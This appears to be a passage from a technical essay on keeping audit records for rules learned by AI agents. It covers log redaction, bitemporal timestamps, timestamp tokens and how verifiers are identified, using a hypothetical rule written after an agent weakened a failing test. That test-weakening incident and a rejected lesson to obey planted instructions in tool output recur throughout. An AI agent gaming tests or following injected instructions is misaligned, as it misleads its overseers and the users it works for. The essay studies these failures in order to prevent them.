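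The strongest objection to keeping raw logs is that they contain things that should not be kept or widely shared. The trace behind R-17 could include a password in a configuration file, a customer's details in the test data, or private source code. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists auditing that protects privacy as an open challenge for agent systems.

Redacting a log can destroy evidence without protecting anyone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using simulated workflows with planted faults. In one case, a user requested customer A's 64 records and the workflow returned 16 records belonging to customer B. The researchers had a diagnostic program read a redacted log and propose a repair, then reran the workflow to see whether the output was correct. They also tested whether a matching program could identify the requested customer from the same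 log.

| Version of the log | Faulty runs with correct output after the diagnosis (of 210) | Runs in which the matching program identified the customer (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of text that looks like an identifier | 140 | 225 |
| Removal of fields known to hold personal data | 140 | 221 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Both ordinary kinds of redaction removed the information that showed the records belonged to the wrong customer. They also missed identifiers elsewhere in the log, such as an encoded email address. The more successful versions preserved the comparison between customers through comparison facts or pseudonyms. A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". Pseudonyms replace each customer's identifiers with a code that stays the same throughout the run, so a reader can see that two customers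 differ without knowing who they are.

For an audit, pseudonyms have an important advantage over comparison facts. A comparison fact is a short summary, so a reviewer has to trust whoever produced it. Comparison facts also cover only the questions that someone thought to ask in advance. When Xu and colleagues tried a separately written diagnostic program on 42 faulty runs, its output was correct for all 42 with pseudonyms and for 39 with comparison facts.

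Neither version guarantees anonymity. The researchers designed the pseudonyms to cover the same kinds of identifier that the matching program searched for, so the zeros in the table may be too optimistic. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs from either version of the log. Removing certain counts from the comparison-fact version stopped this attack without reducing the original program's repairs.

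How much redaction harms a later check depends on what the reviewer wants to know. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for working out which agent wrote each part of a text, and the method worked almost as well when names and email addresses were replaced with placeholders. *RedAct* (2026) describes redaction that protects an agent's working methods from copying. This redaction keeps 91.0 to 96.6 per cent of the audit information measured, including final answers and tool names, but it also inserts watermarks that slightly increase the number of tool calls in the trace. A reviewer might therefore need the original to tell which calls really happened.

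It therefore makes sense to keep the original under restricted access and give most reviewers a version with pseudonyms. Since redaction changes the data, the two versions need separate hashes, and the record should name the tool that produced the redacted version. A reviewer without access to the original could ask its custodian to run a check and report the result. This protects the data, but the reviewer would have to trust the custodian to run the check properly.

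### Storage and deletion

Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in their largest setting can generate up to 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), or about 40 megabytes at roughly four characters per token. A typical run of their system evaluates about 60 programs. Even if every evaluation reached the maximum, the logs would total around 2.4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

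Snapshots of files and databases can be much larger than the logs, though a system can save space by storing only what changed. An operator could also keep full logs for the runs behind active rules and a sample of the rest. Reading the logs may take more effort than storing them. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding test, the coding agent read a median of only 82 files per round, using search commands to choose them. A human reviewer would need both the log and pointers to its relevant parts.

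Deletion is a harder problem because privacy commitments or the law may require an operator to delete a log after a fixed period, while R-17 continues to affect agents for years. The log's hash would remain in the record, but a reviewer could not use it to check whether the agent had weakened a test.

The operator should therefore decide what to do with the rule before the log expires. If the operator may lawfully keep a version with pseudonyms longer, that version could preserve much of the evidence. Otherwise, someone independent of the proposer could compare the rule with the original log and sign a statement of what they found. Later reviewers would have to rely on that statement, so it should describe the events in detail, not just confirm that the rule was justified. If neither is possible, the operator could retire R-17 or look for newer runs that support it.

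## Which dates and times does the record need?

The record needs a separate, labelled time for each event in a rule's history. If R-17 carried only the date 3 March 2026, a reviewer could not tell whether that was the day an agent weakened the test, a proposer drafted the rule or the rule began to affect agents. She might then blame R-17 for failing to stop something that happened before it was in force.

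The hypothetical dates below show R-17's record as it might look on 12 March 2026.

| Event | Question its time answers | R-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | When did the agent weaken the test? | 3 March, corrected to 2 March |
| Logging | When did the rule system store the trace? | 3 March |
| Proposal | When did the proposer draft the rule, and so which traces could it have read? | 4 March |
| Verification | When did the rule pass its check, and so which wording did the check cover? | 6 March |
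| Activation | From when could the rule affect an agent? | 9 March |
| Change | When did a new version replace this wording? | Not yet |
| Withdrawal | When did the rule stop affecting agents? | Not yet |

Some of these events can happen more than once, since a system such as VEPA may suspend a rule and later restore it. The record therefore needs to list the periods when the rule was active, not just one start date. A withdrawal time differs from an expiry date, which someone sets in advance.

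### A failure between verification and activation

On 8 March, an agent weakens a second test. R-17 has already passed verification but will not become active until the next day, so the rule has not failed. If anything, the incident is more evidence that the rule is needed. A reviewer might still ask why R-17 went unused for three days, but that question is about how the operator activates rules, not about R-17's wording.

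If the record held only the verification date, she would probably conclude that R-17 had been in force and had not worked. MemGuard's format has no activation time, so a record in that format would probably lead her to the same conclusion.

Some systems make activating a rule a separate event. *Mandato* describes Dedalo, a system for sorting documents in Italian municipalities, in which rules that emerge from statistics take effect only after a formal administrative act. This act would give a reviewer a date and a responsible person to look for. When software activates a rule automatically, a reviewer can look up the activation time only if the software recorded it.

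The record needs the time a rule became active as well as the date. If R-17 became active at 09:00 on 9 March, a reviewer who had only the date couldn't tell whether it applied to an edit made that morning. She would also need the time zone, because the agent and the rule system may run in different countries. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a store of facts for language models to search, avoids confusion between time zones by recording every time in UTC, the international reference time.

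### When something happened and when the system recorded it

On 12 March, someone discovers that the clock on the developer's machine was a day fast when the first agent weakened its test. The machine dated the change to the afternoon of 3 March, but it happened on the afternoon of 2 March. Nothing had looked wrong because the rule system, which has its own clock, correctly recorded that it collected the trace on the evening of 3 March.

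Overwriting the wrong date could make an earlier decision hard to understand. Suppose the team had switched the agent to a new model on the morning of 3 March. Before the correction, the new model appeared from the record to have weakened the test, so the team used that model to verify R-17. A reviewer who saw only the corrected date would wonder why the team had not used the old model. With both dates, she could see that the choice made sense at the time and that the team may now need to repeat the check.

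Databases have long faced the same problem. Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, distinguish valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the database stored it. In their example, a university promotes Merrie from associate to full professor on 1 December 1982, but nobody enters the promotion until 15 December. The database as it stood on 10 December therefore gives her rank on 5 December as associate professor, while the database as it stood on 20 December gives it as full professor.

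A database that keeps only one of these times loses information. With transaction time alone, it can show what it contained on any past day, but it cannot record that Merrie's promotion took effect two weeks before anyone entered it. With valid time alone, people can correct the promotion date, but the database keeps no record that it was ever wrong.

Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998), in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*, use the word "bitemporal" for data with both times. In R-17's record, the date of the first failure would have two entries:

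| Date of the failure (valid time) | Entry current from (transaction time) | Entry current until |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 3 March | 12 March |
| 2 March | 12 March | Still current |

The correction closes the first entry and adds a second. A reviewer reads the second entry to find out when the agent weakened the test, and the first to find out what information the team had when they verified R-17 on 6 March.

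Jensen and colleagues explain that users normally supply valid times, while the database generates transaction times, which cannot lie in the future and which nobody can change once they have passed. A valid time can lie in the future, so an operator could enter on 6 March that R-17 will be active from 9 March. That entry would be wrong if the release was delayed by a day. It would be safer for the software that applies the rule to supply the activation time when it first applies it.

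Some memory systems for agents already work this way. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the program that saves a memory supplies its valid time and the database assigns the transaction time. An update closes the old version and creates a new one, and a deletion also leaves the old version in the store. *LEDGER* (2026), another agent memory system, defines both times but treats them as the same, so a fact counts as true from the moment someone states it. That would not work for R-17, whose first trace reached the rule system a day after the failure.

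The record needs both times for a rule's status as well as for the date of a failure. Suppose the record listed R-17 as active on 10 March and now lists it as inactive. The operator may have withdrawn the rule, or someone may have discovered that it never took effect because an update did not install. R-17 could have blocked an edit on 10 March only in the first case. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes more generally that a record with a single time cannot distinguish a change in the world from a later correction to the system's information.

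### Which rules applied to a run

Even accurate times may not show whether a rule applied. Suppose an agent starts a run to fix a bug at 08:50 on 9 March, rule R-17 becomes active at 09:00, and the agent weakens a test at 09:10. If the system loads its rules at the start of each run, R-17 did not apply, but if it loads them before each action, R-17 should have stopped the edit.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that controls and records agents' actions, such as payments. When Janus accepts a new task, it records which version of its own processing rules applies, along with the policy that decides which actions need approval. Janus supplies the version number, so the agent cannot choose a more lenient version. It then applies those rules until the task ends, even if newer ones appear.

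Janus uses the same version number when it reads the log later. To work out what state a task reached, it replays the task's records under the rules that applied when the task began. A rule change that makes a once-permitted sequence illegal gets a new version number, so older tasks keep their original meaning. If the software no longer supports an old version, it does not read the task, because the meaning of the records would have to be guessed.

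Arslan's first rule change shows why this is useful. Under version 1, an agent could ask for approval of an amount of 100 and then change the amount to 1,000,000 before anyone answered. Janus would apply the approval to the larger amount. Version 2 forbids the switch, so if Janus replayed an old log under version 2, the log would seem to contain an impossible event. Replayed under version 1, the log correctly shows that Janus allowed the switch at the time, and a separate audit check warns the reviewer that it happened.

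Arslan tests this by replaying a set of old logs after every change to the code. Janus has had three rule changes, and the results for the older logs stayed identical each time. The test covers only the situations in those logs, so it could miss a change that someone forgot to give a new version number. Only Arslan has deployed Janus, and its rules are written by people, not learned from failures.

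The idea should still carry over to learned rules. If every run began by listing the active rules and their versions, the list for the run of 8 March would not include R-17. A reviewer could then see, without comparing any times, that the rule had not failed, which would help if one of the clocks was wrong. The operator would have to keep the wording of every old version, since a version number is useless without the text. Under this approach, a new rule would not protect runs already in progress, so the operator might need to stop and restart them if the rule was urgent.

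### Who supplies the time

The record should name the clock behind each recorded time, because a time is only as reliable as its source. When the developer's machine is found to have been a day fast, a reviewer can look for other times that came from the same clock. If that machine also dated the second incident, for example, the agent may have weakened the second test on 7 March.

The agent is the least reliable source of dates and times. A language model might guess the date it writes in its report or copy it from a file. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) considers agents' reports about themselves useful but insufficient, because the agent under investigation may be the one describing what happened.

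The host (the software and machine that run the agent) is usually a better source of timestamps because it can stamp each event without involving the model. Its clock can still be wrong, and its operator can change it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. A hash or signature on the log would not reveal a time that was already wrong when the host wrote it.

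An independent time-stamping authority can provide evidence that does not depend on the host's clock. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define a procedure for this, commonly known as RFC 3161:

1. The rule system computes a hash of the data, such as R-17's trace, and sends only the hash to the authority.
2. The authority adds the time from a trustworthy clock and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
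3. The rule system checks the signature and confirms that the token contains the right hash.

The authority never sees the trace, so the procedure does not expose any secrets in it, but the authority also cannot check whether the trace is true.

The token proves that the data existed by the time stated in it. If the rule system obtained a token for R-17's trace on the evening of 3 March, the token would prove that the team did not invent the trace on 12 March to justify the rule. The token would not prove when the agent weakened the test, or that the agent weakened it at all. *TimeMark* (2026) identifies the same gap for AI-generated text, where a file's timestamp certifies when someone created or registered the file, not when the model generated the text.

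A token can still expose some clock errors. Suppose the host had requested one as soon as the run ended on 2 March. The trace would have dated the run 3 March, but the token would have proved that the trace already existed on 2 March, so someone could have found the fast clock immediately. A slow clock would be harder to detect, because a trace dated 1 March with a token from 2 March might only mean that the host waited a day to request the token.

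The record should keep the host's time and the timestamp token's time in separate fields. Brömme's sample record does something similar, with one field for the local system's time for an event and another that points to later outside evidence. The two times are more useful together if the gap between them is short. Brömme notes that combining many records under one outside timestamp can save money but makes the timing less immediate. With one token each night, for example, a reviewer could confirm that the day's records existed by that night, but not the order in which the system created them.

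Order can be uncertain even with separate tokens. A token may include its accuracy, such as one second either way. If the tokens for R-17's verification and activation both have that accuracy, their times must be more than two seconds apart to prove which came first. This would not matter for R-17, because the two events were three days apart, but an automated system might verify and activate a rule within the same second. RFC 3161 lets an authority guarantee that its own tokens are in the right order, and a system this fast would need that guarantee.

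An authority also may not be independent, because RFC 3161 allows an organisation to run one for internal use. An outside reviewer would then still be relying on the operator's word. If someone steals an authority's signing key, they can produce backdated tokens, so a reviewer can't trust any token signed with that key on its own. RFC 3161 suggests getting a second token from a different authority as one protection. It also recommends time-stamping old tokens again, because every signing key has a limited life. A rule such as R-17 could stay active for years, so the operator would need to renew the tokens behind it before the original key becomes too weak to trust.

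## Who or what verified the rule, and what did it check?

R-17's record shows that the rule passed a check on 6 March. That could mean a program found no errors in the rule's format, or that agents behaved better with the rule in forty trial runs. The record should therefore name the verifier, the test and the result.

### What a pass means

There are five common kinds of verifier, and a system may combine several of them. A pass from each would tell a reviewer something different about R-17:

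| Verifier | What a pass means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human approver | A named person accepted the rule | Whether the person read the trace or thought about side effects |
| Deterministic program | The rule has a valid form and meets fixed conditions, such as not contradicting another rule | Whether the rule is a good idea |
| Test environment | Agents did well enough with the rule on a particular set of tasks | Whether they would do as well on other tasks |
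| Language-model judge | A model found the rule or its evidence convincing | Whether the model was right, and whether it would give the same answer again |
| Accumulated user feedback | Enough labelled cases agreed with the rule's decisions | Whether the labels are correct and the cases typical |

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a reviewer who has the program and the rule can repeat the check exactly. If the rule was checked in a test environment, the reviewer can rerun the tests only if the tasks and the agent's model are still available. If a person approved the rule, the reviewer can ask for the reasons, but the person may not remember them a year later.

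No kind of verifier is best for every purpose. A program can prove that R-17 never contradicts another rule, which testing could do only by covering every possible case. But the same program would pass a rule that told agents to delete every failing test, as long as the rule was in the right format.

### How VEPA checks a rule

VEPA combines a program with accumulated feedback. Nguyen and colleagues describe the following steps:

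1. A language model, the parser, translates each of the agent's actions into a "typed event". This has eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The fields take values from fixed lists, such as "public" or "confidential" for the sensitivity of data. The parser enters "unknown" if it cannot tell.
2. VEPA receives feedback on some of its decisions and sorts those cases into failures and correct decisions.
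3. A second language model proposes a change to the set of rules. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. The verifier program checks that every condition uses an existing field, a supported comparison and a listed value. It also checks that no two rules can give opposite decisions on the same event.
5. VEPA scores each valid set on how many failures it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves. After at most 30 proposals, it chooses the set whose weaker score is highest.
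6. VEPA tests the evidence for each rule in the chosen set and activates only the rules with enough support.

The check for contradictions covers every event that the fields can describe, including events no agent has produced. For example, one rule might forbid sending confidential data outside the organisation, while another allows any transfer the user has authorised. Both rules cover an authorised transfer of confidential data to an outsider, so the verifier would reject the rule set. It would also return that transfer as a counterexample, which the proposer would receive on later attempts.

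In VEPA's format, R-17 might block an action that edits a failing test for any purpose other than "test correction". This would work only if the fixed lists included those values. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that VEPA cannot learn a rule about something its fields cannot express until someone extends the fields.

Missing information can also change what R-17 does. VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so an unknown purpose counts as "not test correction". If the parser could not determine the purpose of a test edit, R-17 would block the edit even if the user had asked for it. The proposer could avoid this by exempting edits with an unknown purpose, but then an agent whose purpose was unclear could weaken a test. The verifier would accept either version because both are well formed.

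Nothing in VEPA verifies the parser. If the parser mistook an edit to a test for an edit to the source code, R-17 would not apply, and the decision log would show a decision that was correct only for the misread event. R-17's record should therefore name the parser's model and the version of the field lists. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a newer parser model, VEPA still outperformed the other systems they tested. Its overall accuracy held up, but the two models may still fill in the fields differently.

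### How many supporting cases are enough

If every error rate is equally likely at the start, as in the earlier example, the error rate of a rule with *s* supporting cases and no contradictions follows the distribution Beta(1, *s* + 1). The probability that the error rate is at most *q* is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*s* + 1). Setting this probability to 0.95 gives the 95th percentile:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

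Replacing 0.05 with 0.5 gives the median, the value that the error rate is equally likely to be above or below. The two estimates are far apart when there are few cases:

| Supporting cases, with none against | Median estimate of the error rate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1% | 24% |
| 13 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 58 | 1.2% | Just under 5% |

If the estimated error rate must not exceed 5 per cent, a rule would need 58 supporting cases when the estimate is the 95th percentile, but only 13 when it is the median. Nguyen and colleagues use the median in their experiments so that rules can take effect sooner when feedback is scarce. With the median, one contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51. A rule with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions still has a 49 per cent chance of an error rate above 5 per cent.

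The same evidence can therefore pass or fail depending on the settings. If R-17 had 20 supporting cases and no contradictions, it would be active at the median and inactive at the 95th percentile. A reviewer would need the counts, the percentile and the limit to know how strong the pass was.

When the proposer changes a rule, VEPA discards the old score, returns to the original assumption, and scores the new version on all the past cases it covers. Support for the old wording therefore doesn't count towards the new version. The new score can still be too favourable, because the proposer may have read many of those cases before writing the change.

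Suppose R-17 wrongly blocked three edits and the proposer then added an exception for exactly those edits. The new version would no longer cover them, so all three contradictions would disappear from its score, even though no new case had tested the exception. Nguyen and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest counting only cases that the proposer has not used, or only those that arrive after the change. Either option would delay activation. A record could keep separate counts for cases from before and after the change, so a reviewer could see how much of the support was new.

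VEPA also repeats the test after each round of feedback, which gives a weak rule many chances to pass by luck. The estimate applies to a single test, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it holds over a series of repeated tests.

Feedback may also be harder to get in everyday use. The experiments used recorded actions with known labels, so VEPA could learn that it had wrongly refused an action. If R-17 blocked an edit in a real project, nobody would see what the edit would have done. The developer might complain, but if they just made the change by hand, R-17's count of contradictions would stay too low.

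### What VEPA's results show about the two checks

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a stream of actions from three safety and security benchmarks. After each round, they revealed the correct labels for half of the actions. They compared VEPA with LiSA and with AGrail, a guardrail that keeps a changing safety checklist in ordinary language. In a second test, they reversed 10 per cent of the revealed labels. The final F1 scores were approximately:

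| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 per cent of labels reversed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

VEPA still scored highest when the labels were faulty, although its score fell by more than either of the other systems' scores. The scores in the table cover only actions for which VEPA had an active rule. On the separate benchmarks, its active rules covered about 80 to 89 per cent of actions by the final round. A language model can decide the remaining actions, and this combination also did better than the other systems.

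The researchers then removed parts of VEPA and scored each version on the whole stream. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier program and by 0.03 without the evidence test. Invalid and contradictory rules therefore seem to have done more damage on this stream than rules with little support.

The second figure may understate the value of the evidence test. The scoring counted an action as a mistake if no active rule covered it, so a version that immediately activated every rule gained credit for covering more actions. The evidence test might also matter more when some labels are wrong.

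### Testing a rule on an agent

VEPA checks rules against past events but does not run an agent to see how a rule changes its behaviour. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does run an agent for this purpose, called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). It tests lessons that an agent draws from its own experience. Most of the paper's examples are about completing tasks, but the method could also apply to safety rules that work as advice.

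The researchers first studied what happens when an agent stores lessons without testing them. They tried each lesson on four groups of tasks: the original task and close variations, other tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but called for different behaviour, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped where they should but did harm on the tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on both those tasks and the ones the agent could already do. Narrowing a harmful lesson sometimes removed much of the harm while keeping the benefit.

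FGSE therefore turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts. For R-17, they might be:

- **Precondition:** the user asks for a bug fix, and a test fails because of the bug.
- **Behaviour:** the agent changes the source code, leaves the test alone and reruns it.
- **Expected effect:** the bug is gone and the test is unchanged.
- **Verifier:** a set of hidden tests that the agent cannot edit.

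FGSE then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of test cases, which it calls probes. The verifier scores each run from 0 to 1. The numbers and limits below are FGSE's defaults, and the examples are for R-17:

| Probe set | Number | Condition for a pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-transfer | 8 | The average score rises by at least 0.03 | A bug in another project makes a test fail |
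| Falsification | 16 | At most 5 per cent of probes fail | A user asks for a new rounding method, so an old test no longer applies |
| Regression | 16 | The average loss is at most 0.01 | The agent adds a new test, which it could already do |

A falsification probe fails if the lesson lowers the score or the expected effect does not occur. One failure in 16 probes is 6.25 per cent, so a lesson can pass only with no failures. Even 16 successes are limited evidence, because the same formula as before gives a 95th percentile of about 16 per cent for the failure rate. This calculation treats the probes as a random sample, but FGSE chooses cases likely to expose a problem. The failure rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower, or it could be higher if the probes miss a common situation.

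The rounding example would probably expose a flaw in R-17. The user asked to change how the program behaves, not to correct a test, so R-17's exception does not clearly apply. The agent would have to either leave an outdated test in place or break the rule. If a lesson helps on target tasks but its failures have something in common, FGSE narrows the lesson's precondition once and repeats the tests. If the lesson still fails, FGSE rejects it.

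Tang and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson failed 3 of 16 falsification probes because it also applied to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. FGSE narrowed it to requests that explicitly asked for a new time and matched exactly one event. The new version failed none of the probes, though its average gain on target tasks fell from 10.4 to 7.6 per cent.

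FGSE rejected another lesson that told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The lesson helped on several target tasks, so it might have passed a test of usefulness alone. It failed 5 of the 16 falsification probes, some of which contained planted malicious instructions.

The researchers also measured the effects of changing parts of the process. The results below are for agents running the model DeepSeek-V3.1. An adopted lesson counts as harmful if it makes the agent do worse on tasks kept out of the learning process.

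| Version of FGSE | Failures on falsification probes | Harmful lessons among those adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No falsification probes | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| Language-model judge in place of executable checks | 13.8% | 9.4% |

Without the falsification probes, the share of harmful lessons almost tripled. This suggests that a record showing only that a rule fixed its original problem is weak evidence that the rule was safe to adopt.

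### What FGSE records about each test

FGSE keeps an audit record for every lesson it adopts. The record contains:

- the full hypothesis;
- the target-transfer, falsification and regression probes;
- the change in score on every probe;
- the average gain on target tasks;
- the failure rate on falsification probes;
- the average loss on regression probes;
- a running score of how often the lesson has failed since adoption.

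This is much more useful than the single score MemGuard stores. A reviewer of R-17 could check whether any of the probes involved a requested change in behaviour. If none did, she would know that the pass was no evidence about the rounding example.

The record does not include dates, the model that proposed the lesson, or the verifier's version. In a published example, the verifier field contains only the name "booking_database_state_validator". If someone later fixed a bug in that program, a reviewer could not tell whether the lesson had passed the faulty version or the fixed one.

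The model that proposes a lesson also fills in the verifier field, so it helps choose how FGSE will grade that lesson. It might choose "all visible tests pass" as the check for R-17. An agent that weakens a test would satisfy that check, so R-17 could appear to make agents worse. The choice of verifier also limits the probes, because FGSE leaves out any case the verifier cannot score.

The record also needs to include the settings. In one run that Tang and colleagues describe, FGSE adopted 104 of 380 candidates, with an average failure rate of 1.28 per cent on the falsification probes. With 16 probes and a limit of 5 per cent, that average would have to be zero, because a single failure is 6.25 per cent. The run may have used other settings, but the published description does not give them.

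### What the verifier identifier should name

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software from tampering between source code and finished package, offers a useful precedent. Its *verification summary* is a standard format for stating that a verifier checked a package against a policy. Anyone who trusts the verifier can rely on the result without repeating the check or seeing the evidence. A similar summary could help an operator who cannot share R-17's logs, though an outside reviewer would then depend entirely on the verifier.

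Most of the format carries over to a learned rule. The entries for R-17 are hypothetical:

| What to name | Where SLSA's format puts it | Entry for R-17 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule version checked | Name and hash of the package | R-17, version 1, and a hash of its wording |
| The responsible party | Identifier of the verifier | The operator's agent-safety team |
| The program or model version | Version of each part of the verifier | Test program 2.3, with the agent's model and settings |
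| The prompt or test set | Address and hash of each piece of evidence | A hash of the 40 test tasks |
| The criterion | Address and hash of the policy | FGSE's three default limits |
| The result | "Passed" or "failed" | Passed: average gain 0.08, no failures in 16 falsification tasks, average loss 0.004 |

SLSA added the verifier's version number later. Its list of changes since version 1.0 includes extra details about the verifier, and its newer schema has a field for the version of each component. Without the version number, two results from the same program could differ and a reader would not know that the program had changed between them.

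This criterion matters because "passed" can mean very little. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* shows a completed statement for a Java package. The statement names the verifier as Macaron 0.10.0, gives the time of the check to a fraction of a second and reports "PASSED". But the policy, included in full, requires only one check on how the package was built, and the statement lists no SLSA security levels as met. A reader who saw only the result might assume the package had passed a much broader inspection.

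SLSA's result is one word, but R-17's record should also include the measurements so that a reviewer can apply a stricter limit without repeating the test. Besides pass and fail, the record should allow a third result for checks that did not finish, so that nobody mistakes a crashed test for either.

The identifier should include the agent's model as well as the test program. After discovering the clock error, for example, the team would need to find every rule it had tested on the wrong model. It could do this quickly only if each verification result included the model's name.

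### Identifying a language-model judge

A language-model judge is harder to identify than an ordinary program because its answer depends on the model, the prompt and the settings. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses of engineered systems, such as automatic brakes. The tool follows Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method that starts with possible losses, then identifies the unsafe actions that could cause them and the constraints that would prevent those actions.

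The researchers applied the method to the tool itself. The hazards they found included model calls that nobody logged, results from different model versions that a reader could not tell apart, and instructions that changed between runs. The tool therefore saves a file for each run with:

- the version of the tool and its code;
- the model, its temperature (which controls how much its answers vary) and its seed (the starting number for random choices);
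- hashes of the system description and the instructions;
- the full command that started the run.

A separate log lists the time of each model call, with hashes of the prompt and the response. The same information would identify a judge that checked R-17. The prompt matters as much as the model's name, because a judge that receives only the proposer's explanation performs a different check from one that receives the trace.

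The choice of model also makes a large difference. Tetteh and colleagues gave two pairs of models the same instructions for analysing the tool. A keyword search found all eight expected governance principles in the stronger pair's analyses, but only three in the weaker pair's. If a judge reports no problems with R-17, a reviewer needs to know whether the judge could have found any.

A reviewer may be unable to repeat the check even with a complete identifier. Tetteh and colleagues note that companies can change the models they host without notice, and that a service may send the same request to different machines. In three runs of the self-analysis at temperature zero, each with a different seed, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe actions every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 253, with a standard deviation of about 17. One of the researchers' early findings also disappeared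 when they repeated the experiment under more controlled conditions.

The operator should keep the judge's full prompt and response, with the same protections as the raw logs. Meta-STPA stores only their hashes by default, to limit the exposure of sensitive data. Without the response itself, a reviewer could not learn why the judge accepted R-17.

### When the proposer and verifier are the same model

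A model that verifies its own proposed rule may repeat its original mistake. In *Phantom Guardrails*, the model glm-5.1 proposed a guard based on the mistaken premise that playing a square twice broke a rule. If glm-5.1 had also verified the guard, it might well have accepted it for the same reason. The experiment did not test this, so it is only a reason for caution.

FGSE's results give some support to that caution. The share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6 to 9.4 per cent when a language-model judge replaced the executable checks. This comparison shows a weakness in model judgement in general, but it does not distinguish judges that share the proposer's model from judges that use a different one.

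A verifier described as independent can still be connected to the work it checks. Tetteh and colleagues used what they call an independent judge, GPT-4o, to confirm the findings of their keyword search. The judge was independent of the keyword search, as the researchers intended, but the analyses it judged came from GPT-4o itself and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. The judge and the keyword search agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.39 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

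Using a different model to verify a rule helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Three of the five models in *Phantom Guardrails* invented the same rule violation, so a proposer and a verifier from that group could have agreed on a failure that never happened. Models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

A verifier can also depend on the proposer's evidence. VEPA's counting program shares nothing with its language model, but it can count the same cases the model used to write a rule. For R-17, an independent check would need a different verifier and at least some traces the proposer had not seen.

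An operator could measure a verifier's independence by planting faulty rules among the real proposals. One might cite a trace in which nothing went wrong, and another might be R-17 without its exception. If the proposer's own model accepted 8 of 20 planted rules and another verifier accepted 2, the operator would have good reason to prefer the other verifier. The record could include the verifier's name and its results on the planted rules. It should also name the proposer's model and version, so that a reviewer can see whether the proposer and verifier are the same model.

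### Human approval given by habit

A person can answer questions that the other verifiers cannot, such as whether a company wants its agents to ask before changing any test. But the approval is useful only if the person has considered the question. If an engineer accepted 50 proposed rules in ten minutes, the record would show 50 approvals by a qualified person, just as it would if she had spent an hour on each.

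A reviewer's past results might not reveal that she approves every rule without reading it. If 45 of 50 rules were sound, she would have made the right decision 90 per cent of the time. Planted faulty rules would expose the habit, because she would accept those too. The share of proposals she rejects is a weaker sign, since a low share might only mean that the proposals were good.

If Meta-STPA's automatic checks find an error, the engineer must give a written reason before the tool will produce a PDF or send the analysis by email. The tool saves the reason word for word but checks only that it is not blank, so "fine" would be accepted. A reviewer could still see that the engineer had written only that.

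For R-17, the record should show which version the approver saw, whether she had the trace or only the proposer's explanation, when she received the proposal and when she decided. The form could also have a field where she describes one legitimate edit the rule might block. If she wrote "a test that no longer applies after a requested change to rounding", the team would have a sign that she had thought about the rule and a new case to test before activating it.

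## Where and for how long does a rule hold, and what happens when it changes?

The wording of R-17 doesn't mention a project, a model or an end date. A company could therefore apply the rule to all its agents for years, even though the team that adopted it had little more evidence than one incident and forty test tasks. A rule's validity scope is the range of conditions, systems and dates for which someone has shown or declared that the rule holds. The record should list the scope the team declared separately from the scope it showed.

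### Declared scope and tested scope

In their survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, define the scope of a stored item as the user, task, tool, time or group that may use it. A learned rule also has exceptions, and its usefulness may depend on the agent's model. The table divides the scope of R-17 into six parts, with hypothetical evidence:

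| Part of the scope | Declared for version 1 | Covered by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | Any failing test | Tests that fail because of a bug in the code |
| Exceptions | The task asks for a test correction | Two of the 40 test tasks |
| Tools and environment | Not stated | One coding agent in one repository |
| Organisation | Not stated | One development team |
| Model version | Not stated | The old model in the original failure, the new model in the tests |
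| Period | From 9 March 2026, with no end | 2 to 6 March 2026 |

The table lists two models because the clock error led the team to test R-17 on the wrong one. Nobody has shown that the rule prevents the failure in the model that caused it, or that the new model needs the rule.

A rule is useful only if it covers more than its original incident, so a gap between the two columns is to be expected. A second team that wants to adopt R-17 can see from the table which conditions are new and test the rule there first.

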